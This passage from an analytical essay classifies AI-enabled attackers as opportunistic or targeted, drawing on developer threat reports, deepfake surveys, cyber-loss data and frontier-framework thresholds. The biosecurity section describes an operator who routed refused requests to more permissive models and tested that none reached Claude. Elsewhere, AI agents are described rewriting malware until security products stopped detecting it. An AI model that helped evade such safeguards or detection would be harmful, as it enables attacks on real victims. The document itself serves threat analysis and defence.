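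Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that once they break a defence, it stays broken. The defences then only cause delay, and safety depends on detecting the attacker in time. Lohn's example has 15 defences that each take 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection on each attempt. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that any of them gets through undetected is under 5%. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million.

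These results rely on the defences being independent. One administrator's stolen password may get an intruder past several of them at once, which would make 15 defences behave more like five. The learning model also assumes the defender repairs everything after each detection, but many organisations in Verizon's data take more than a month to fix a known flaw.

The model also implies that people with few defences are less safe. If someone has three defences that each fail 43% of the time, a single attack has an 8% chance of success, and ten independent attacks have a 56% chance of at least one success. An opportunistic attacker doesn't need to succeed against any particular household. One such attack on each of a million households would succeed against about 80,000 of them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes a similar argument about poorly defended organisations, many of which have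 escaped attack only because attacking them wasn't worth anyone's time.

### Tailored attacks on victims nobody specifically wanted

AI changes how much effort an attacker can spend on a victim, but not why the attacker chose them, so the distinction between opportunistic and targeted attackers remains. The simulated attacker in the German study was opportunistic, even though each email referred to the recipient's own work. The attacker wrote to thousands of people because their addresses were available, and any recipient's password would have sufficed. A stalker who used the same software on a former partner would still be a targeted attacker.

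AI now lets attackers closely tailor an attack to someone they had no specific wish to target, so people can no longer assume they are too unimportant to receive a convincing, personal attack. It makes sense to treat such attacks as a third type, carried out by the same two types of attacker. Czybik and colleagues similarly describe AI spear phishing as a "middle ground between indiscriminate broadcast attacks and highly sophisticated compromises".

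Resisting the first attempt may also protect people less than it used to. Opportunistic attackers move on because persistence costs money, but using AI to write ten different emails to the same person costs about 30 cents, less than paying a human to spend seven minutes writing one. Attackers still have reason to move on at any stage that needs a human, such as a long negotiation. They may also use their savings to pursue richer victims instead of more victims, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls "target uplift".

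The time AI saves matters less to most targeted attackers, who were already willing to spend hours or weeks on one victim. Heiding and colleagues prefer full automation except in such cases. Their example is the 2016 email that gave hackers access to the account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A few minutes of human attention is very little to spend on a victim that valuable.

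Investigators will find it harder to tell opportunistic attackers from targeted ones. An email that mentioned someone's colleagues and latest project used to be good evidence that the sender had singled that person out. Now the sender may have used AI to tailor an email to everyone in the staff directory, and an investigator would need to check other employees' inboxes to find out.

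## Recorded AI misuse by both kinds of attacker

Reports by AI developers are unusually good evidence of how attackers choose victims. When someone uses a company's model to plan or carry out an attack, the company can often read the list of targets and what the attacker hoped to get from them. The attacker's instructions to the model might show whether they wanted a particular victim, which a tailored email no longer does.

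Recorded cases are poor evidence of how common each kind of attacker is. Most of the cases below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". A campaign against 20 ministries and embassies is more likely to appear in such a report than a man asking a chatbot how to follow his ex-wife. Outside confirmation is also limited. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks that involved AI or probably did, had 289 entries by 17 November 2026, and 201 of them had only one independent publisher.

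### Taking whatever is open

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes an almost purely opportunistic attacker. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group, probably motivated by money, broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. They scanned the Internet for firewalls with exposed login pages and tried common passwords. AWS found no sign that they preferred any industry.

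This attacker usually failed against hardened targets, meaning systems with current patches, strong authentication and active monitoring, and then moved on to easier ones. In their notes, the attacker recorded repeated failures and admitted that one victim's most important systems were "well-protected". But they didn't always move on immediately. In one case they gave an AI model a complete map of a victim's internal network and asked for a plan to reach the machines that their existing tools couldn't. Asking a model takes almost no effort, so even an attacker with no particular interest in a victim can try again.

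Some organisations owned several of the 600 firewalls, so there were fewer than 600 victims. The attacker stole complete sets of login credentials from multiple organisations and went after their backups, which ransomware gangs often destroy before demanding payment. AWS does not report that any ransomware attack followed, so the harm may have been much smaller than one would expect from the number of break-ins.

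A campaign from the previous summer is easier to mistake for the work of someone who had studied sensitive organisations and picked them out. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used its model Claude to steal data and threaten to publish it, apparently hitting at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. In the ransom notes, the criminal quoted each victim's finances and threatened it with its industry's regulators.

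Anthropic describes the targeting as opportunistic. The criminal scanned thousands of systems that employees use to connect from home, looking for vulnerable ones, and tailored the demands only after stealing the data. Anthropic also published a simulated work log that lists several companies as "abandoned targets". That would fit an opportunist, but a simulation is weak evidence of what the criminal did. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, although Anthropic says elsewhere that some demands exceeded $500,000. It doesn't report whether anyone paid.

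The 2026 report includes a larger operation by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals large amounts of data and demands money not to publish it. Anthropic tracks these affiliates as GTG-50014 and describes them as "smash-and-grab opportunists". One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys that developers had left inside by mistake, so any company whose key turned up was a potential victim.

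The victims included an airline with tens of millions of passenger records and a technology provider that lost more than a terabyte of data. Some break-ins also affected customers of the companies that the criminals broke into. The criminals took data belonging to about 200 customer organisations from one software provider and to thousands from another. They had not chosen those customers and did not need to find a weakness in their systems.

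Anthropic's label is based on how these criminals found their victims, since Anthropic gives little detail about what they did when a victim resisted. Some of their later behaviour looks more focused. They kept attacking a non-profit after the original breach, and one of them studied published reports of software flaws while working on specific companies. Ransomware gangs often narrow their focus in the same way.

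A Chinese app studio (GTG-15001) found victims even more easily, because they came to its apps. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps whose users paid to exchange messages with people, most of whom were fictitious. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per user.

Herley's account of the Nigerian scam implies that scammers would tell a more believable story if correspondence took little effort, and this studio did. It even tried to keep sceptical users. The apps included roughly one real person for every three AI personas. The studio paid these people to make video calls and follow users on social media, and it needed their labour only when a user wanted proof.

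Such a scam can be opportunistic rather than targeted even if its victims all belong to one group. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that sought young men in Indonesia. The scammers would presumably have accepted any young man there as a victim.

### Working from a list

Targeted attackers also use AI to attack many victims at once, so a large number of victims doesn't prove that an attack was opportunistic. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes a campaign against roughly 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Human operators gave Claude each target and approved major steps, such as starting to exploit a flaw,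 while Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, so most of the 30 organisations may have kept the group out. It is unclear how hard the group would have tried to get into the rest, because Anthropic banned the group's accounts over the ten days after it detected the campaign. The group's behaviour after a break-in is better evidence of focus. It apparently handed its access to other teams to continue spying, whereas a thief would have sold the data and left.

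A Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, provides more evidence of persistence. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian intelligence hackers behind the SolarWinds operation. Its operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone manufacturers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected their malicious software, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer detected it, whereas Amazon's opportunist would have moved on to another target.

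The Russian group also looked for ways around its victims' defences. It broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels, collected information about the guests, and used it to find people connected with Ukraine. Most guests were probably of no interest to the group and became victims only because of where they were staying. The group used opportunistic attacks to support a targeted one, as with the hijacked home computers that Collins and colleagues had in mind.

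The group obtained emails from at least eight organisations and a drone maker's complete software kit, which it spent several days taking apart. It also stole more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, although the authority had no obvious link to Ukraine or drones. The group's superiors may have asked for those records, or it may have come across an easy target.

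GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), had a broader group of targets: European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, along with their software suppliers. The attacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on their list. In one case, the attacker also tampered with the victim's backups so that restoring them would have given the attacker access again.

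The hacktivist wanted to harm a political movement and could have done so through any of these organisations. The attack was targeted at the movement as a whole, but one party office could perhaps have escaped by being better protected than the others, as a retailer might when thieves are looking for card numbers. The movement's ordinary supporters may have suffered most. The attacker combined the stolen files with data from older breaches and published a dark-web site where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the movement.

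### Surveillance of dissidents

Governments often have to identify dissidents before they can monitor them. An Iranian unit that Anthropic associates with the state's security forces used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Its parent organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. In China, a user with links to a police academy obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from filing a petition, summoning them for questioning or watching their movements.

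A security service also faces Herley's classification problem, but it can tolerate far more false positives than a criminal can, and these errors mainly harm the people it wrongly identifies. Once it has someone's name, that person can't divert its attention by being harder to watch than a neighbour.

Some of the surveillance extended abroad. A local Chinese security bureau asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. OpenAI independently found similar activity by a user of its models, aimed at dissidents and critics around the world. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI thought the user's requests indicated a "sustained" effort by Chinese law enforcement to suppress dissent. An AI company may see a dossier but not what the police do with it, so the harm to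 the people named is mostly unknown.

### Many victims and one prize

Some attackers want a specific thing but will take it from any victim who has it. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, had previously stolen from hotel-booking and financial companies. In one case they stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, either from the victim or from other criminals. They then began targeting AI companies. After one method worked, they repeated it with small changes against about thirty of these companies in four days.

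Anthropic reports that the criminal's stated goal was access to a Claude model it hadn't yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed, but stole some companies' AI credentials along the way. For any one of the thirty companies, this was an opportunistic attack, and better protection would probably have sent the criminal on to the next. Anthropic, however, faced a targeted attacker who wanted only that model and kept looking for other ways to reach it. An analyst using VERIS, which allows one answer per incident, might label these attacks differently depending on which company reported them.

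A surveillance operation in Syria had the same structure. Its operator, whom Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government, wanted information about particular units of Uyghur fighters in the Syrian army, but chose potential informants by how easily they could be paid or pressured. The operator used Claude to sort through messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and identify people with money problems, doubts about the cause or relatives still in Xinjiang.

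### Abuse by people the victim knows

Attackers who are the victim's partner, classmate or acquaintance barely appear in these company reports. Their requests may involve nothing more technical than editing a photograph. Many use apps made to "undress" people, and the operators of those apps don't publish threat reports. Surveys and court cases provide better evidence of this misuse.

In March 2025 Thorn, an American child-protection charity, published a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. About 6% said somebody had made a fake nude image of them, 13% knew a victim, and 2% admitted to making such images. In February 2026 UNICEF estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. These headline figures don't separate offenders the victims knew from strangers.

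Three times as many people in Thorn's survey reported being victims as admitted making the images. Some offenders surely didn't admit it, but each offender may also have several victims. In December 2024, prosecutors in Pennsylvania accused two teenage boys of making 347 sexual images and videos of 60 girls and young women, many of them schoolmates. Making that many fakes by hand would have taken skill and a lot of time. AI may therefore be changing this kind of abuse in a way Bellovin's example of the vengeful neighbour doesn't capture. A boy who makes images of every girl in his class has picked people he knows, but may not be particularly focused on any one of them.

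Stalkers target one person for much longer. In January 2025 a Massachusetts man agreed to plead guilty to cyberstalking a university professor he had harassed for years. He had set up AI chatbots that impersonated her in sexual conversations, gave out her home address and invited men to visit. He already had her address and details about her family, so he didn't need to break into anything, and a stronger password would not have helped her.

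The maker of a sexual deepfake may not know the victim. The AI Incident Database's *Cybercriminals* page lists a January 2025 sextortion campaign that reportedly used fake explicit images of a television meteorologist in Nashville. Criminals looking for money could have chosen her because her face was familiar and pictures of her were easy to find. In that case the attack would be opportunistic, even though the images depicted a specific person.

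No available count shows what share of AI misuse comes from people the victim knows. Even a rough comparison is difficult because each entry in *AI Hacking Incidents* is a published operation that may have had many victims, whereas UNICEF's figure estimates individual victims from survey answers. Still, the gap between 1.2 million children in a year and 289 published attacks suggests that threat reports leave out one of the most common ways people use AI to harm others.

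### What 832 banned accounts have in common

Individual cases can't show whether misuse in general is becoming more dangerous. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score out of 100, made up of three parts:

- up to 35 points for the user, including technical skill, clarity of malicious intent and efforts to avoid detection
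- up to 35 points for how much the model could contribute to the harm, including whether the user had access to tools that can act automatically
- up to 30 points for the actual or potential consequences

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. More users asked for help inside networks they had already entered, not just with preparation. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify the user's techniques, so 56% is not an estimate for all malicious users.

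Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. After Guru and colleagues removed the points for skill, the correlation between skill and the remaining points was r = 0.28. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8% of the variation in those points (r² = 0.08).

Skill may matter more than this correlation suggests, for two reasons. First, Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so the grade reflects how capable someone appeared while already getting help from AI. Second, the sample includes only banned accounts. An unskilled user who achieved nothing alarming was less likely to be banned, while a skilled user might be banned for preparation alone. Leaving out the harmless beginners makes beginners as a group look more dangerous, which weakens the correlation.

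Guru and colleagues also note that the six highest-scoring accounts stay in the same order when skill is removed from the score. This is less informative than it sounds, because the remaining components make up most of the score.

The Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 of the attack techniques that Guru and colleagues counted, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk users used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to its use of Claude to carry out successive stages of an attack with little supervision. Someone had to build that system, so the result may show that a different skill, organising AI agents, now matters.

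The score doesn't account for how a user chose victims, so a stalker and a spammer could receive the same score. The study therefore can't show whether targeted attackers are more dangerous than opportunistic ones.

### Does intent now matter more than skill?

Anthropic argues from its 2026 cases that criminals and state-sponsored groups now have access to the same capabilities, so the main difference between them "is no longer sophistication but intent". It cites the hacktivist, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the Russian spies, who all ran campaigns against many victims that would previously have required teams of people. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) summarises this as AI having removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers. Townsend (2026) reports a similar warning from Google about attackers with few resources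 in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

The opportunist described by AWS is a good counterexample. AWS rated this attacker's own ability as low to medium. AI supplied accurate instructions, but the attacker couldn't adapt when a victim's network differed from the plan, or work out why an attempt had failed. The attacker broke into hundreds of firewalls but largely failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. An intelligence agency with the same AI models would presumably have done better.

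Both companies agree that AI lets attackers operate at a larger scale. In CRN's *AI Let 'Unsophisticated' Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*, Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, emphasises that this attacker's scale once took substantial resources and expertise. Whether AI can also get an unskilled attacker past a good defence is still disputed. Anthropic's best evidence that it can is the hacktivist, who used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw and break into at least four websites. However, Anthropic doesn't establish how capable the hacktivist was beforehand. Measuring uplift, the extra harm or success that someone achieves with AI, requires some idea of what they could have done without it.

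The two companies' samples are also biased in opposite directions by how the cases were found, so neither can show what a typical attacker gains from AI. Amazon could study its attacker closely because they left their plans, notes and stolen passwords on a server that anyone could open. A more skilled attacker would probably have hidden them. Anthropic selected notable operations, which favours people who accomplished a lot.

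The firewall campaign ended in February 2026, and models have improved considerably since then, so some of the problems that stopped its attacker may no longer stop a similar one. Older evidence is an even weaker guide to current attacks. In October 2025, OpenAI found that malicious users mostly added AI to their existing ways of working. By the following summer, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself in most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's report.

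For now, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's. The number of victims and the variety of an attacker's tools no longer indicate a large, skilled team, but how an attacker responds to an unexpected obstacle probably still indicates skill.

Intent is also an imperfect way to tell attackers apart. It can be hard to identify, as Anthropic found with scientists whose work on viruses and toxins could have served either medicine or weapons. It also doesn't determine how attackers choose victims, since spies can be opportunistic too. Anthropic classes GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, as an espionage operation. Yet the group targeted about fifty organisations in fields including education, retail, energy and healthcare, and some of its break-ins began wherever it had found a weak password or an exposed control panel.

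A company deciding how to protect itself therefore needs to know what its likely attackers do after a first attempt fails. Knowing that they are spies or criminals helps little. Published cases seldom describe how attackers respond to failure, but Amazon documented one who gave up on difficult victims, and Anthropic documented Russian spies who kept changing their tools until the tools worked. For most other campaigns, the only evidence of the attackers' focus on particular victims is how they chose their targets.

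## Which attackers could cause catastrophic harm

How closely an attacker focuses on particular victims is a poor guide to the scale of harm. A stalker may focus on one person and harm only that person, while someone who releases a worm can harm millions of people without choosing any of them. Losses become very large when small ones add up across many victims, when one flaw exposes thousands of systems at once, or when someone deliberately attacks a system that a whole country needs. Each of these requires a different degree of focus. Weapons meant to kill many people don't fit the distinction between opportunistic and targeted attackers very well.

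### Many small losses

If an attack is scalable, small losses can add up to a large total even when the attacker has no interest in any particular victim. The Chinese studio's AI personas, for example, talked with at least 25,000 dating-app users in two weeks. Anthropic doesn't report what the users lost. If each lost $100, an invented figure, and the studio kept finding new users at the same rate, it would take about $65 million in a year. More than 150 such studios would have to operate all year to cause $10 billion in losses, roughly the damage from the worst single cyberattack.

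Data on past losses also suggest that small incidents contribute little to the total. In a database of cyber losses from 2008 to 2020, *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found that the mean loss was about 160 times the median. The smaller half of the incidents therefore account for at most 0.3% of all the money lost. Only 0.17% of incidents cost more than $1 billion. Such databases probably miss most thefts of a few hundred dollars from individuals, so the true share of small losses is higher.

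Small attacks could do more harm if the victims provide essential services. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) expects AI to make it worthwhile for skilled attackers to target small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. A gang could then disable dozens of small water companies without caring which towns they served.

### One flaw in many systems

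In April 2017, hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency had developed to exploit a flaw in Windows. The next month, the WannaCry worm used it to infect up to 10,000 computers an hour and caused about $4 billion in losses, according to Columbia SIPA (2022).

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was among the worst affected, although the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) states that it was not the specific target. The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run its hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption without being locked out, some because they had shut down their own email as a precaution. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Every infected organisation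 had an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows.

The British health department later estimated that WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million, of which £72 million came after the outbreak itself (Digital Health, 2018). Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, but found no significant change in activity across all trusts. If about one trust in seven loses 6% of its admissions, the national total falls by less than 1%, which would be hard to detect, so the finding doesn't show that other hospitals made up the difference.

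At a White House (2017) briefing blaming North Korea for WannaCry, presidential adviser Tom Bossert said that "the quality of the defenses", rather than the attacker's intent, determined where the damage fell. This makes WannaCry an opportunistic attack, even if the attacker was a government that wanted havoc more than money.

NotPetya, released on 27 June 2017, had a much narrower purpose. According to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), Russian military intelligence wanted to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. The attackers hid the malware in accounting software that Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes. It demanded a ransom but had no way to track the codes that would unlock victims' files. *NotPetya (2017)*, a case summary from the NATO-affiliated cyber-defence centre CCDCOE, says the malware was meant to spread only through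 internal networks, probably to keep the attack more targeted. But a multinational company's internal network can connect its Kyiv office to its offices in other countries.

Eight large companies outside Ukraine and Russia reported total losses of about $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, with the damage concentrated among customers that had few alternative suppliers. CCDCOE gives a worldwide estimate of more than $10 billion.

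The NotPetya attackers targeted Ukraine, but the attack on Merck was neither targeted nor opportunistic. They hadn't chosen Merck and gained nothing from its losses, so being harder to attack than its competitors would not have led them to choose another company. Patching was only a partial defence, because NotPetya could steal passwords from an unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones. The attack could also harm Merck's customers even if none of their own computers were infected.

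Crosignani and colleagues describe the attack's spread beyond Ukraine as inadvertent, while the American government called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" (The Japan Times, 2018). Both descriptions can be right, because the attackers may not have wanted to stop Maersk's ships, but they released code that spread by itself through companies with offices abroad.

AI can make shared weaknesses more dangerous without finding a new exploit like EternalBlue. Anthropic reports that a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and then collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. An attacker who wanted to destroy data rather than steal it might have used the same access to do so.

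### Deliberate attacks on infrastructure

The same Russian unit had allegedly attacked Ukraine's electricity grid before it released NotPetya. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) describes an indictment accusing its officers of a series of attacks between December 2015 and December 2016, in which two pieces of malware each caused blackouts. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the unit was a targeted attacker in the strictest sense, because it kept attacking Ukrainian institutions for a year and a less protected grid in another country would have been no use to it.

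However, the unit's NotPetya attack was more costly than these focused attacks. Crosignani and colleagues call it the most damaging cyberattack in history, and much of its measured cost fell on companies the unit had no known reason to attack.

Opportunists can also disrupt infrastructure. Ransomware halted Colonial Pipeline, the largest pipeline system for refined oil products in the United States, for several days in 2021. In one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, the criminals claimed they could remotely control the electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. But disrupting a particular place at a particular time, such as a capital city during an invasion, requires focus. A gang that wants a ransom also has a reason to let its victim restore service, while an enemy government may want the disruption to last.

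### Weapons meant to kill many people

Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may not care who the victims are. This resembles opportunism, but "weakest victim" is a poor description of the target. If guards deter the attacker from one stadium, another crowd will serve the same purpose, so protecting the first may save the people there without reducing the number of deaths. Because the attacker is committed to the aim rather than to particular victims, they may also change methods instead of giving up, like the terrorists who turned to assassination when embassies became harder to attack. Their persistence and willingness to change methods matter more than how they choose victims.

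Getting a weapon is probably much harder for them than finding a crowd. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, describes several remaining obstacles to making biological and chemical weapons, including obtaining equipment and regulated materials and doing difficult laboratory work. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. One model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. But studies of whether AI helps people complete harmless substitute tasks have had mixed results. A recent study found that it helped substantially, while earlier studies, which had few participants and used weaker models, found that it helped little or not at all.

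Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills. If it mainly helps skilled people, the danger comes from a fairly small group working faster, whereas helping novices could let many more people attempt an attack and make it more likely that one of them wants to kill on a large scale.

Anthropic published five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't assert that they intended harm.

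| Who used Claude | Stated purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models | A grant application for research on altering the chikungunya virus, to be done at a military institute | Classifiers blocked the requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. |
| A researcher in a country Anthropic doesn't serve | Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Classifiers restricted the researcher to weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help. |
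| A customer of another reseller | A grant application for research on weakening poxviruses | Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour. |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | New medicines based on animal venoms | Claude helped with little interference from classifiers. Anthropic later banned the account. |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigned toxins, mainly for medical use | Claude helped, and the researcher told it to keep descriptions vague in progress reports. Anthropic later banned the accounts. |

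The operator in the first case showed the kind of persistence that a safeguard would have to withstand. They built their software to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. But the operator was selling a service to scientists, and nothing published suggests that they wanted to kill anyone. The case is good evidence that a determined user can get around one company's refusals, but we can infer little from it about what a mass murderer could achieve.

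The person using a model may also not know the purpose of the work. Anthropic compares these cases with Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A developer that looked only for users who said they wanted to cause harm would have missed nearly all of them. Treating every such user as a threat would be just as wrong. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

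### Frequent harm or rare disaster

Planners disagree about whether to prioritise common attacks or rare, determined attackers. The security company Recorded Future (2025) argued that targeted violence and sabotage by domestic extremists in the United States were more frequent and more often successful than their mass-casualty attacks, and so probably posed a greater threat. The think tank CSIS (2025) judged the terrorist threat to be lower than when organised groups were carrying out mass-casualty attacks, and found that lone actors or small groups now commit most domestic attacks.

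Both assessments concern physical attacks, but the reasoning also applies to AI misuse. Fraud and sexual deepfakes are harming people now, while nobody has established that AI has helped anyone carry out a biological attack. The opposing argument is that past attacks are a poor guide to future ones if AI gives lone actors abilities that once required an organisation. Even without new abilities, the frequency of attacks can change quickly. Recorded Future's *Iran War’s Secondary Effects Shape 2026 US Violent Extremism* (2026) reports a substantial rise since July 2025 in mass-casualty attacks and plots by supporters of Islamic State, alongside more assassinations and assassination attempts.

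Part of the disagreement comes from who is planning. A rare disaster is unlikely to hit any single company, so a company can sensibly concentrate on common attacks. A government has to plan for a disaster anywhere in the country, and the developer of a widely used AI model is in a similar position.

The rest depends largely on how bad the worst attacks could be. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Minor misuse costs a million people $500 each per year, or $500 million in total. Determined attackers succeed ten times a year, each time causing at least L = $10 million in damage. The chance that one of these attacks causes at least x in damage is

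Pr(X ≥ x) = (L/x)^b

up to a maximum of $1 trillion. The smaller b is, the more likely extreme losses are, which statisticians call a heavier tail. With r as the ratio of the maximum to the minimum loss, here 100,000, the average loss per attack is

L · [1 + (r^(1−b) − 1)/(1 − b)]

or L · (1 + ln r) when b is exactly 1.

| Tail exponent b | Expected loss per year from determined attackers | Attacks costing $1 billion or more | Chance of a decade without one |
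|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $0.3 billion | One every 100 years | 90% |
| 1.0 | $1.25 billion | One every 10 years | 37% |
| 0.7 | $10.3 billion | One every 2.5 years | 2% |

Minor misuse is a larger problem than determined attackers if b is 1.5, but a smaller one if b is 1. Ten years without a billion-dollar attack would be unsurprising in either case, so we might not learn which assumption was right until it was too late. If b is 0.7, raising the assumed maximum loss to $10 trillion roughly doubles the expected loss, to about $21 billion a year. The same change makes almost no difference if b is 1.5.

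Research on actual cyber losses hasn't settled the value of b. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008) estimated it at 0.7, give or take 0.1, for the number of people whose personal data each incident exposed. At that value, the average would be infinite if incidents had no maximum size. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analysed complaints to the French gendarmerie and concluded that the expected loss is finite, which requires b to be above 1. The studies measured different things, and complaints to a police force probably include few losses as large as Merck's. The choice of curve matters too, and *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that an extremely heavy-tailed Pareto and a lognormal both described hacking breaches well. No comparable record exists for AI-assisted biological attacks,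 so any value of b would be a guess.

The same spending can sometimes reduce both frequent and extreme losses. Patching Windows in early 2017 would have protected an NHS trust from ordinary criminals as well as from WannaCry. Measures against biological weapons, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, don't stop fraud, and the case for them depends much more on preventing rare, extreme losses.

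## How risk frameworks and evaluations represent the victim

An AI developer has to judge how dangerous a model is before anyone has used it against a real victim. Most large developers set thresholds in documents called frontier AI frameworks. A threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. If a model can do it, the developer adds safeguards or delays the release.

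Several of the best-known thresholds for cyberattacks refer to victims with good defences. These thresholds suit the threat from targeted attackers, but a model could make opportunists far more productive without breaking into a well-defended target.

### What the thresholds assume

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the thresholds of six member companies as of January 2026. Most of the companies had settled on two concerns: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Four of the companies describe the victim in quite different ways.

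| Threshold | Deciding words | Implied victim |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, High** | "reasonably hardened targets" or "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | A fairly well-defended system, or anyone whose software has a useful flaw |
| **OpenAI, Critical** | "many hardened real-world critical systems" or "hardened targets" | Well-defended systems, some of them essential |
| **Anthropic** | "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Not specified, though one example is an extensive, hard-to-detect intrusion |
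| **Google DeepMind** | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not specified, so the harm could fall on one victim or on millions |
| **Meta, Cyber 1** | "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" | One well-defended organisation |
| **Meta, Cyber 2** | "current popular, security-best-practices software" | Everyone who uses a well-made, popular program |
| **Meta, Cyber 3** | "scaled long form fraud and scams" | Many individuals or companies |

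Two of the four companies have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic's wording comes from version 2.2, which the company replaced in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is now at version 3.1, which added another kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains. The table therefore shows how these two companies described the victim at the start of the year, which may differ from what they require now. OpenAI was still using its Critical wording in September.

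Meta's third threshold is the only one in the table that mentions individuals. Its example is a long scam in which the fraudster wins the victim's trust before taking their money. A model would cross the threshold if it could run such scams from start to finish for much less than criminals charge for the same service. This resembles Herley's reasoning because it depends on the attacker's costs and not on how well the victims protect themselves.

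OpenAI's High threshold is harder to interpret. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the threshold is meant to prevent a large increase in the volume of existing kinds of attack, which would mostly be opportunistic. Yet one of its two examples of a dangerous model can attack "reasonably hardened targets". The examples follow the word "including", so OpenAI could also apply the threshold to a model that automates attacks on badly defended systems, though a strict reader might conclude that such a model does not meet the threshold.

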